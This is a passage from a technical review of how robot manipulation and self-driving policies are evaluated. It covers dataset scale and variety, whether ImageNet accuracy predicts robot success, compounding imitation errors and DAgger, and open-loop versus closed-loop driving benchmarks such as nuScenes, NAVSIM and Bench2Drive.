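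There is weak evidence that the robot does worse further from its training data. Across ten test arrangements, those further from the balls in the 12-demonstration set tended to have lower success rates (ρ = −0.63, p = 0.053). When Cowling compared arrangements for policies with the same amount of data, the correlation averaged only −0.26 and was not significant. The correlation was clearest at 12 demonstrations and absent at 200, where every test ball had a training ball within 11 millimetres. Ten arrangements are too few to separate the effect of distance from other difficulties, such as a ball partly out of view.

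The choice of n also changes what Bubeck and Sellke's law implies for a large policy. One of Cowling's policies was π0.5, which has 4.1 billion parameters and receives 301,056 values per decision from two cameras. If each frame counts as an example, n × d is 3.1 × 10¹⁰, more than seven times the number of parameters, so the network is too small for a smooth fit. If each of the 200 arrangements counts as one example, n × d is 6 × 10⁷, about one seventieth of the number of parameters, so the network is more than large enough. Researchers need a defensible way to count examples before they can use the law to judge whether such a policy could be robust.

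### Large robot collections

Few laboratories now train only on their own demonstrations, because they can start from a model pretrained on much larger collections. Open X-Embodiment, which a group of research institutions put together in 2023, pools 60 existing datasets, with more than a million episodes from 22 types of robot. DROID, released in 2024, has 76,000 demonstrations by about 50 people, who moved identical robot arms between homes, offices and laboratories over a year. AgiBot World, a 2025 collection from a Chinese robot maker, has about a million episodes of 217 tasks from around 100 robots.

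| Collection | Episodes | Hours | Scenes | Episodes per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | More than 1 million | – | About 300 | More than 3,000 |
| DROID | 76,000 | 350 | 564 | About 135 |
| AgiBot World | About 1 million | Nearly 3,000 | 106 | About 9,400 |

Open X-Embodiment and AgiBot World each have about as many episodes as ImageNet's subset has images, so the 2022 claim no longer holds for the largest public collections, even counting whole episodes. DROID has the fewest episodes of the three, about one for every 17 images in the ImageNet subset, but the most scenes. The other two contain thousands of episodes recorded in the same place.

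Private collections are larger still. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours of manipulation data, growing by about 10,000 hours a week. At ten frames a second from one camera, the 270,000 hours would contain 9.7 billion frames, several thousand times as many as the images in ImageNet's subset. The company has not published the data, so outsiders can't check how many different places and objects the recordings cover.

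### Why variety counts for more than repetition

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Lin, Hu and colleagues measured how much variety in the training data helps. They collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations across many environments and objects, then trained policies on subsets that differed in the number of environments, objects and demonstrations. They tested the policies in more than 15,000 real-robot rollouts, with environments and objects absent from training.

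A policy's performance in new environments and with new objects roughly followed a power law in the number of training environments and objects. The number of demonstrations mattered much less, and beyond a certain number for each environment or object, more demonstrations had almost no effect.

This fits the reasoning about effective sample count. The fiftieth demonstration in one kitchen adds a slightly different hand movement with the same worktop and lamp, so it gives the policy no evidence that the worktop's colour is irrelevant. A demonstration in a new kitchen changes the worktop, lamp and background at once, so a policy that relied on any of them will make errors in training and have to adjust. Cowling describes the map of ball positions as a small-scale analogue, where more demonstrations helped because they covered the table more densely.

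Based on this finding, Lin and colleagues recommended collecting data in as many environments as possible, with a different object in each. They suggested about 32 environments with 50 demonstrations each, or 1,600 in total. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data to train policies for two new tasks, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. That is a small fraction of the data in the large collections, but the goal was also much narrower.

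The robot tests involved ordinary changes of place and object, without an attacker. The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that protection against worst-case perturbations is far more demanding. The best network there learned from 300 million generated pictures of ten kinds of object and still failed on a quarter of the attacked images. A robotics team could visit 32 kitchens, but most teams could not collect twenty times as many truly different situations for every halving of the data term. It is unknown whether robot policies follow the same slow curve, since the exponent of 0.23 comes from 32 × 32 pictures and a single family of networks.

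## Whether ImageNet performance carries over to robots

Networks that score higher on ImageNet almost always score higher on new photographs of the same kind, but a network's ImageNet score is a poor predictor of how well a robot will perform with it. Pretraining on ImageNet still helps a robot that has few demonstrations of its own.

### New test images for old benchmarks

Researchers had tuned networks against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for about ten years, so the best scores might have reflected overfitting to those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets that matched the old ones as closely as possible. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same web collection, and two of the researchers labelled them under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000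 Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same years as the originals and paid Mechanical Turk workers to confirm what each one showed. They then ran networks published over a decade on the old and new sets.

Every network did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet network from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the networks hardly changed, however. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, came 64th on both ImageNet sets. Straight lines fit the results well, with accuracies in percent:

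$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The later networks' lead therefore grew on the new images, whereas it would have shrunk if years of tuning had only fitted those networks to the old ones. This is strong evidence that progress on the two benchmarks was real, at least for photographs collected in the same way.

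The ranking is less reliable for networks with nearly equal scores. The network that ranked fourth on the old ImageNet set, with 82.5%, came first on the new one. It and the previous leader both scored 72.2% there. With 10,000 test images, chance alone can change a network's accuracy by about one percentage point.

Chance can't explain a drop of 11 points, and Recht and colleagues traced it to how they picked the images. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr photographs, all with correct labels. In one, workers recognised the intended object about as often as in the original set (73% of the time, against 71%), and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. In another, they kept the photographs that workers recognised most often (93% of the time on average), and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. An ImageNet score is therefore a poor guide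 to how often a network will be right on another camera's pictures, even where it ranks networks correctly.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the order survives. Give each network j a skill $s_j$ and each picture a difficulty τ, and let the network classify the picture correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

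$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every network's accuracy, but the most skilled network still comes first. This model is offered as an illustration, not as the true explanation. In this model, the ranking stays the same because a single skill decides the results on both tests. Controlling a robot may take other skills as well.

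The same experiment included an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy on the new images almost exactly matched the trend across the other networks, so resistance to small worst-case changes gave it no extra protection against the change of images. This agrees with the simulated driving results, in which adversarial training led to more crashes in an unfamiliar season.

Accuracy falls much further when the new pictures differ more from ImageNet's. ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs that paid workers took of everyday objects, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. Its makers reported a drop of about 40 to 45% from ImageNet. Borji (2021) objected in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* that ImageNet photographs usually show one object, while ObjectNet scenes show several. Cropping each picture to the labelled object raised accuracy by 20 to 30%, and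 from 27% to 70% for bananas, but did not close the gap. A robot's camera usually captures cluttered scenes too, so the uncropped result is more relevant to a policy that takes in the whole picture. Borji also summarises an earlier test of 204 ImageNet networks, in which robustness to artificial changes such as added noise only weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

### Pretraining

Robot engineers use ImageNet classifiers for pretraining and rarely to name objects. In pretraining, a network first learns from a large image collection and is then adapted to a small set of robot examples. Engineers keep the encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and add a usually much smaller part, the head, which turns the features into actions. They can freeze the encoder and train only the head, or fine-tune the encoder as well. Lechner and colleagues froze most of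 their gesture network, which they had pretrained on ImageNet.

Researchers pretrain robot encoders on ImageNet in the hope that edges, surfaces and objects look much the same to a robot as in web photographs, so that the demonstrations need only teach the task. This often works. *CLASS* (2025), which presents a method for training robot encoders, compared ImageNet-pretrained starting parameters with random ones on three tasks, and the random ones did worse on all of them. On a pushing task with randomly changing colours, starting from random parameters reduced success by 64%.

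ImageNet pretraining does not always help robot policies. In *Emergent Active Perception and Dexterity of Simulated Humanoids from Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated humanoid learned to pick up objects by trial and error using frozen ImageNet features, but it succeeded less often than with an encoder trained from scratch. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that ImageNet pretraining lowered the average success of a policy with a ResNet-34 encoder from 82.1% to 74.5% on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Most of the drop came from one group of tasks, where success fell from 72.8% to 37.0%. Pretraining helped on the longest tasks.

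### Which pictures to learn from

In 2023 many roboticists expected video of people handling objects to be better pretraining material than ImageNet. Dasari, Srirama and colleagues tested this in *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training* (2023) by pretraining the same vision transformer on a million images from each of five collections. They used masked auto-encoding, which needs no labels because it hides three quarters of each image and trains the network to fill in the hidden part. They then fine-tuned each network on at most 50 demonstrations per task, for 13 simulated tasks and three tasks on a real arm (stacking blocks, pouring almonds and loading a toaster).

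| Source of the million images | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72% | 41% |
| Kinetics (YouTube clips of human actions) | 69% | 44% |
| 100 Days of Hands (YouTube clips of people handling objects) | 67% | 38% |
| RoboNet (robots moving objects in bins) | 65% | 30% |
| Ego4D (first-person video of daily life) | 74% | 28% |
| No pretraining | 38% | 0% |

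Each real-arm figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 13-point lead of ImageNet over Ego4D could be chance. The pattern across the five collections is more convincing, because the three that people had curated from the web averaged 41% and the other two averaged 29%. Dasari and colleagues found the same grouping with a different pretraining method. The curated collections probably did better because their images are more varied. Neighbouring video frames look alike and RoboNet comes from a few laboratories, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 balanced classes.

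Doubling a balanced mixture of all five collections from one to two million images left the success rate on a real robot arm at 41%. Adding a million images from 100 Days of Hands to the smaller mixture instead raised it to 60%. This was the best of 15 pretrained networks, so 60% probably overstates its performance somewhat, but the result again suggests that the choice of images matters more than their number. *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap* (2025) reports similar results. Among 23 encoders, larger ones did not consistently score better, and the features of those trained on images of manipulation contained more information about the robot's actions.

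*Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) covers more kinds of task, with 17 simulated tasks that include walking, indoor navigation, and manipulation with arms and robot hands. It first compares five existing encoders with frozen features, and none was best on every task. R3M, trained on first-person video, had the highest success rate on a set of arm tasks, 96.0%, but only 22.7% at finding a named object in a building. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, had the highest success rate on that search task, 56.6%.

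The VC-1 study trained its own encoders on growing collections of first-person video. Adding ImageNet to the largest video collection raised average success from 64.1% to 66.2% for a medium-sized network and from 67.2% to 68.7% for a large one. The gains are small, but ImageNet made up less than a quarter of the combined images. The large network trained on everything, called VC-1, had the best average but did worse than other encoders on several groups of tasks.

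Fine-tuning VC-1 had opposite effects depending on the amount of robot data. Success at navigating to the place shown in a photograph, which the system practised at length in simulation, rose from 70.3% to 81.6%. Success on the arm tasks, which had few demonstrations, fell from 88.8% to 22.7%, probably because the 307-million-parameter network memorised the small dataset.

### ImageNet accuracy as a predictor of robot success

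These two studies examined which images make good training material. Whether a network's ImageNet accuracy predicts how well a robot will perform with it is a separate question. To measure an encoder's ImageNet accuracy, researchers usually freeze the encoder and train a single linear layer on its features to classify images into the 1,000 classes. This test is called a linear probe.

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) studied robustness in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* They put a small policy head on each of 15 frozen encoders and trained it to imitate demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail. They then changed the lighting or textures, or added up to nine distracting objects, and tested the same policies without retraining. R3M and another encoder built for manipulation did very well in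 the training conditions but lost their lead when the scene changed. The best encoder designed for robots ranked seventh of the 15 overall.

For vision transformers, ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of success under these changes. This finding rests on a handful of networks, because only ten of the encoders had a linear probe available and the analysis treated transformers and convolutional networks separately. A much better predictor for transformers was how well the network's attention picked out the objects in a picture. An encoder that attends to a distracting object, such as a sugar box, passes the distraction on to the policy. Burns and colleagues measured how well attention matched the objects with the Jaccard index, which is the area shared by the attended region and the true object, divided by the total area they cover.

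Another test compared two transformers of the same size on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. MoCo-v3, which has a high segmentation score, succeeded in four of ten trials, and an encoder designed for control succeeded in none. That fits the prediction, but ten trials per model are too few to confirm it.

Later work found that the segmentation measure does not predict success everywhere. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, trained policies on nine encoders in three simulators, one of which they used with two robots. They used 50 demonstrations and 100 rollouts per task. They then compared policy success with several scores that are easier to obtain, using Pearson's r, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Their own score trains a linear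 layer to read the true state of the simulated scene from the encoder's features, including the objects' positions and the robot's joint angles.

| Simulated setting | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Reading the scene's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | 0.59 | -0.27 | 0.69 |
| RoboCasa | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | -0.66 | -0.48 | 0.87 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | -0.25 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
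| Average | -0.02 | -0.04 | 0.75 |

With nine encoders, r must be beyond about ±0.67 to differ reliably from zero, and none of the ImageNet correlations is that strong. The table therefore gives no reason to choose an encoder by its ImageNet score, though it also doesn't show that a better score harms the Google robot. Segmentation did best in RoboCasa, where the test scenes differ markedly from the training scenes, as they do in the situation Burns and colleagues studied. The state score has an advantage because it comes from the simulator in which the policies run, but it also predicted success in a small check on a real arm, with five encoders and two tasks.

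ImageNet accuracy was also an unreliable predictor of robot success in the largest recent comparison, *HIVE-Bench*, which tested 20 encoders on 24 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The rank correlation between accuracy and success was 0.07 on the kitchen tasks and 0.38 on the tabletop tasks. Published scores for segmentation, depth and matching points between images were no more reliable.

One cause may be that naming an object takes less information than grasping it. *HIVE-Bench* normally gives the policy a separate set of features for each small patch of the picture. Averaging these into one set per camera view cut success with the encoder DINOv2 from 32.3% to 9.9%. The average may still show that a cup is present, but it loses much of the detail about where the handle is. The ResNet-34 policy that did worse after ImageNet pretraining seems to have had the same problem. Its features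 were enough to identify which task to perform every time, but it completed only 37.0% of the tasks in its weakest group.

### The images behind current robot policies

The encoders in current vision-language-action models come from general computer vision, but few of them were trained on ImageNet labels. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, reports that CLIP was the usual choice at first and that SigLIP and DINOv2 have since replaced it. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with their captions, while DINOv2 learns from pictures without captions or labels. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, more than 300 times the number of images in ImageNet's 1,000-class subset.

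Policy developers usually keep the encoder of the image-and-text model they build on. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) reports that π0.5 uses PaliGemma's SigLIP encoder, the open policy OpenVLA combines SigLIP with DINOv2, and the much smaller SmolVLA keeps the encoder of its base model. Zhang and colleagues also list the Qwen-VL models among those commonly used in open policies. An ImageNet classifier is therefore no longer a close stand-in for a robot's vision system, although both learned mostly from web pictures rather than robot cameras.

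### Features carry over, fine rankings do not

Large advances in general vision do carry over to robots. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a toolkit for training vision-language-action models, replaced the image-and-text part of its policy with the pretrained Qwen3-VL. The new policy beat the earlier version in simulation and its developers' previous best multi-task policy by more than 20 percentage points. Qwen3-VL was both larger and better trained than the part it replaced, so this experiment can't separate the effects of size and training. In *HIVE-Bench*, a transformer trained on labelled images succeeded 13.7% of the time on the kitchen tasks and 18.6% on the tabletop tasks. The newer DINOv2, with the same number of parameters, reached 32.3% and 49.4%.

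Smaller advances on image benchmarks often do not carry over to robots. DINOv3 is better than its predecessor, DINOv2, at dividing photographs into objects at every matched model size, by 1.7 to 6.4 points on a standard benchmark. Yet policies with frozen DINOv3 features did worse than those with DINOv2, by 1 to 9 points on the kitchen tasks and 19 to 22 on the tabletop tasks. An encoder's rank depends on how engineers adapt it as well as on what it learned. After fine-tuning, the 19-point tabletop gap between the standard versions shrank to 3 points, and DINOv3 did slightly better on kitchen tasks with a separate policy for each task.

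The ranking of encoders also depends on the robot and the policy. In *HIVE-Bench*, the rankings of the 20 encoders on the two sets of tasks had a correlation of only 0.43. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) describes six tasks for a robot with dexterous hands. One standard encoder succeeded 93.8% of the time at dispensing soap and another 81.3% at pouring, but both did much worse on other tasks. In *Encoder Winners*, SigLIP gave the lowest action error with SmolVLA, while DINOv2 was best with π0.5 on one of two sets of tasks. That comparison measured error on recorded data, which can rank robot-arm policies in the reverse order of their success.

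*Patch Policy* (2026) reports that five encoders ranked in nearly the same order on any given task across different kinds of policy, with DINOv2 and WebSSL generally the best. The choice of encoder may matter less when demonstrations are plentiful. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) introduces a score that predicted success well for frozen encoders when policies were trained on few demonstrations, but its correlation with success fell to 0.24 with the largest number.

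A test that takes little compute can help narrow the choice of encoder, provided it measures something the robot needs. *HIVE-Bench* trained a small network on each encoder's features to infer the robot's movement from two camera frames. It shortlisted the five encoders with the lowest error, and the best of these came within half a point of the best encoder overall on the tabletop tasks. On the kitchen tasks, the same method did worse than picking five encoders at random.

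## Prediction error and driving quality

Prediction error is the average difference between a policy's outputs and the demonstrator's actions on held-out recordings. It is closer to a robot's task than ImageNet accuracy is. Driving researchers often rely on it because it requires no car or simulator, but like other offline metrics, it doesn't test how the policy handles situations its own steering leads to.

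### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how costly those situations can be. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert encounters. If J is the expected total cost of a run, π the policy and π* the expert, then

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

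If an error did not affect later steps, the extra cost would be at most Tε, the error rate times the number of steps. Image classification works like this, because mislabelling one photograph does not change the next. For an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100. A policy that agrees with the expert 99% of the time on recorded data could therefore go wrong at every step of a real run, if its one error in 100 comes at the first step and it never recovers.

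Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a milder example, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses its previous output as input. One error makes the following outputs wrong until another error happens to reverse it. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

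which is about 29 for an error rate of 1% and 100 steps. On very long sequences, about half of the outputs are wrong however small the error rate.

The T² bound is a worst case, and the actual cost depends on how easily the system recovers. Ross and colleagues express this with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε. On a wide road, an expert can correct a small steering error within a few steps, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. On a mountain road, one wrong turn can end the drive, so u is close to T and the bound is again about T²ε.

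### Collecting data from the policy's own mistakes

The more favourable bound requires a low error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, which ordinary demonstrations do not cover. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect examples of these situations. It starts with a policy trained on expert demonstrations. The policy performs the task while the experimenter records every situation it reaches, and the expert supplies the right action for each one. The experimenter adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data and repeats the process.

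After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one policy has an error rate, in the situations it encounters, close to that of the best single policy on all the collected data. This guarantee is useful only if some policy of the chosen type can fit all that data well.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. The policy calculated the steering from a 25 × 19 pixel image five times a second. When it was trained only on laps driven by a human, more laps did not reduce falls. The laps were so similar that extra ones added frames but hardly any examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never after fifteen. In a second game, a policy trained only on demonstrations often got Mario stuck against obstacles, much as some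 robot arms fail to start moving. The expert always jumped from further away, so the demonstrations did not show how to get free.

DAgger is harder to use on a real car because a half-trained policy has to drive, and the expert has to give the right steering angle for each image without controlling the car. Engineers can get similar data more safely by briefly disturbing an expert's steering and recording the correction, or by training in simulation from off-centre positions, as Amini and colleagues did.

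### Compounding with continuous actions

The T² bound treats each action as either right or wrong. This works for chess moves, but a steering angle almost never equals the human's exactly, so ε would be close to 100%. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) found that errors can compound much faster in such tasks, even when the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially by itself and the expert behaves smoothly and without randomness.

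Even for such well-behaved systems, they constructed tasks on which every smooth, non-random policy learned from demonstrations alone does badly. When the policy is run, its error exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which system produced them. Any smooth, non-random policy that imitates the expert closely makes one of the two systems unstable. A policy that did nothing would be safe, because both systems settle by themselves, but it would not imitate the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, doing nothing eventually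 led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

Action chunking and diffusion policies, both common in robot learning, reduce compounding errors. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once, and the robot carries them out before the policy processes a new observation. A diffusion policy produces an action by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. In the simulation, plain imitation had large compounding errors, a diffusion policy did better, and using it with chunks of four or eight actions improved the results further. Plain imitation also works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's actions keep the system stable.

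These results concern the worst case, and a typical car or robot arm may not behave like the constructed systems. Experiments are needed to measure how much compounding errors matter in practice.

### Steering error and success in the CARLA simulator

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, a simulator with towns, traffic and changeable weather. The networks differed in depth, loss function and training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. The networks controlled only the steering, while an expert program handled the throttle and brakes. At several points during training, the researchers sent each network on 25 trips to a destination and recorded the success rate. Their main results come from a town and weather that were absent from the training data.

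They then compared success with the mean squared steering error on held-out recordings, after discarding the half of the results with the largest error. For recordings of normal driving from one forward-facing camera, the absolute Pearson correlation was only 0.39, so steering error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments when the experimenters disturbed the steering and the expert corrected it. Adding two side cameras, pointed 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77, or about 59% of the variation.

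The theory of compounding error predicts this. A side camera shows the road roughly as it would look from a car that had turned off course, and a disturbance puts the car itself off course. Both therefore test the policy in situations that normal driving seldom includes.

Of two networks with similar prediction error, one completed most trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Both often deviated from the expert's steering, but the one that crashed also made a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly changes an average over hours of driving. In the unfamiliar town, another pair of networks had the same squared error, 0.0066, but one completed 1 of 25 trips and the other 14. In the familiar town, increasing the training data from 5 to 25 hours raised the error from 0.0005 to 0.0007, but success also rose, from 60% to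 76%.

Other ways of calculating the error also helped. With normal recordings from one camera, the correlation with driving quality was 0.61 for absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight than squared error does. It rose to 0.65 when Codevilla and colleagues counted only whether the network correctly chose left, right or straight on. A score that counts errors above a fixed share of the expert's steering angle reached 0.64 and identified the best-driving network in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 6 of 12 for squared error. Neither weighting errors by speed nor adding them up over several steps improved on plain absolute error, although a persistent bias to one side ought to be especially dangerous.

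The closed-loop results are also inexact. With 25 trips, chance alone can easily change a success rate by 10 points, which weakens any correlation with it. Two closed-loop scores, the average share of the route completed and the distance driven between infractions, had a correlation of only 0.44 with each other. A correlation of 0.65 between an offline score and success is therefore not as weak as it looks, but it is still too weak to justify approving a car for the road.

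### A planner without cameras

Averages over recorded driving are also misleading because most driving is easy. When Codevilla and colleagues scored three published networks on real dashboard videos, all three were about 90% accurate on straight stretches but between 32.4% and 50.7% accurate in turns.

The popular nuScenes benchmark has the same imbalance. It contains about 1,000 short recordings, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Researchers usually score a planner on it by the average distance, in metres, between its planned path for the next three seconds and the path the human driver took. They also count how often the planned path would hit a recorded vehicle or pedestrian.

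In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a small network whose only input was 21 numbers, with no camera images. The numbers represented the car's recent path, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average distance error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, a leading planner that uses cameras, but Zhai and colleagues called their network "an impractical toy".

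One objection was that the recent path came from the human driver, so it could reveal part of the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the path and kept only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and command. They compared this network with VAD and UniAD, another leading planner, both of which also received the car's own motion. They added a score for how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road.

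| Planner | Distance from human path | Planned collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

The network without cameras matched the leaders on distance and collisions. The car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, so continuing the current motion is usually a good prediction for three seconds. The command also helps by revealing part of the future, because researchers commonly derive it from the recording. It is "left" if the human driver moved more than two metres left within the next three seconds. The road-edge score was the only one on which both camera planners did better than the network without cameras.

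The last row matters most for robustness research. Blank images reduced VAD's object-detection score from 45.5 to zero, yet the planned path was on average only 9 centimetres further from the human's. Artificial snow, fog, glare and rain also had little effect on the plan. The planner was hardly using its cameras, so a researcher could mistake these results for robustness to bad weather. When Li and colleagues instead halved the speed reading, the distance error rose to 3.19 metres.

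### The rules behind the NAVSIM score

The NAVSIM benchmark replaces distance from the human's path with a set of driving rules. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, the planner receives real sensor data and plans the next four seconds once. A simple simulation then moves the car along the plan on a map, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score, called PDMS, is

$$\text{PDMS} \;=\; \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

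All five terms range from 0 to 1. NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a crash with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along the route as a share of the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any moment the car would crash too soon if it kept its speed and direction. C (comfort) depends on how abruptly the car accelerates.

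A plan that breaks no rule and makes 80% of the possible progress gets a score of (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the car hits a static object, the score halves to 0.46, and if it leaves the road, the score is 0. The score does not depend on distance from the human's path, so a safe plan loses no points for differing from it.

NAVSIM also leaves out easy scenes. A planner that kept a constant speed and direction scored 79% on the full dataset but 22% after the developers removed the scenes in which it did well. On the official test set, a network without cameras or LiDAR scored 65.6, planners with cameras scored at least 83.4, and the human driver scored 94.8. NAVSIM thus largely fixes a weakness of nuScenes, where a planner without cameras could match the leading planners.

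The developers compared 151 planners in the closed-loop simulator nuPlan and found that PDMS agreed with closed-loop performance better than distance-based scores did for each of five types of planner. The planners received the exact positions of other road users instead of images because nuPlan does not simulate cameras.

NAVSIM still doesn't test recovery from errors, because the planner acts only once. A survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), therefore classes the first version as an open-loop test with simulation-based scores. The second version adds a limited form of feedback. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe how it first scores a plan from a real recording, then tests the planner again on artificial camera views from positions near the human's path. These positions lie up to two metres to either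 side, and the developers render the views in advance. Views close to the end of the planner's first plan count most. If the first plan scores $s_1$ and the later ones score $s_2^i$, the result is

$$s = s_1\sum_i w_i\, s_2^i,\qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-\hat{x}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the position of view i, $\hat{x}$ is the point where the first plan ended and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weights add up to 1.

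Across 83 planners, scores on Cao and colleagues' test had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage test. Distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. The improvement over 0.83 may be slightly overstated, because Cao and colleagues chose details of the formula based on how well each variant correlated with the closed-loop score. But the improvement agrees with the CARLA results, where off-course images also made an offline test more informative.

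| Test | What the planner receives after its first plan | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Nothing | Recorded movements |
| NAVSIM, first version | Nothing | Recorded movements |
| NAVSIM, second version | Prepared views near the human's path | React to the car |
| Bench2Drive | New images throughout the drive | React to the car |

### Eight methods on two benchmarks

Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop test in CARLA, with 220 short routes that cover 44 kinds of traffic situation. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction and averaged over the routes. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes a route but hits one vehicle scores 60 for that route.

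*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results to see which offline scores predict the driving score. It first reports a Spearman's ρ of -0.36 between distance from the human's path and the driving score across seven methods (p = 0.43). A negative ρ is expected, since a smaller distance should go with better driving.

The printed value does not match the seven rows of data. Their squared rank differences add up to 64, which gives

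$$\rho \;=\; 1-\frac{6\times 64}{7\times 48} \;\approx\; -0.14$$

Even this weak relationship depends on one old method, TCP, which had the largest distance and the lowest driving score. Without TCP, ρ is +0.37, so larger distances tended to go with better driving. If anything, the corrected figure slightly strengthens Wang and colleagues' conclusion that distance did not predict driving quality.

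Across the eight methods found with published results on both benchmarks, the NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score (p = 0.002), which is consistent with the published figures.

| Method | PDMS | Rank by PDMS | Driving score | Rank by driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 |
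| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 |

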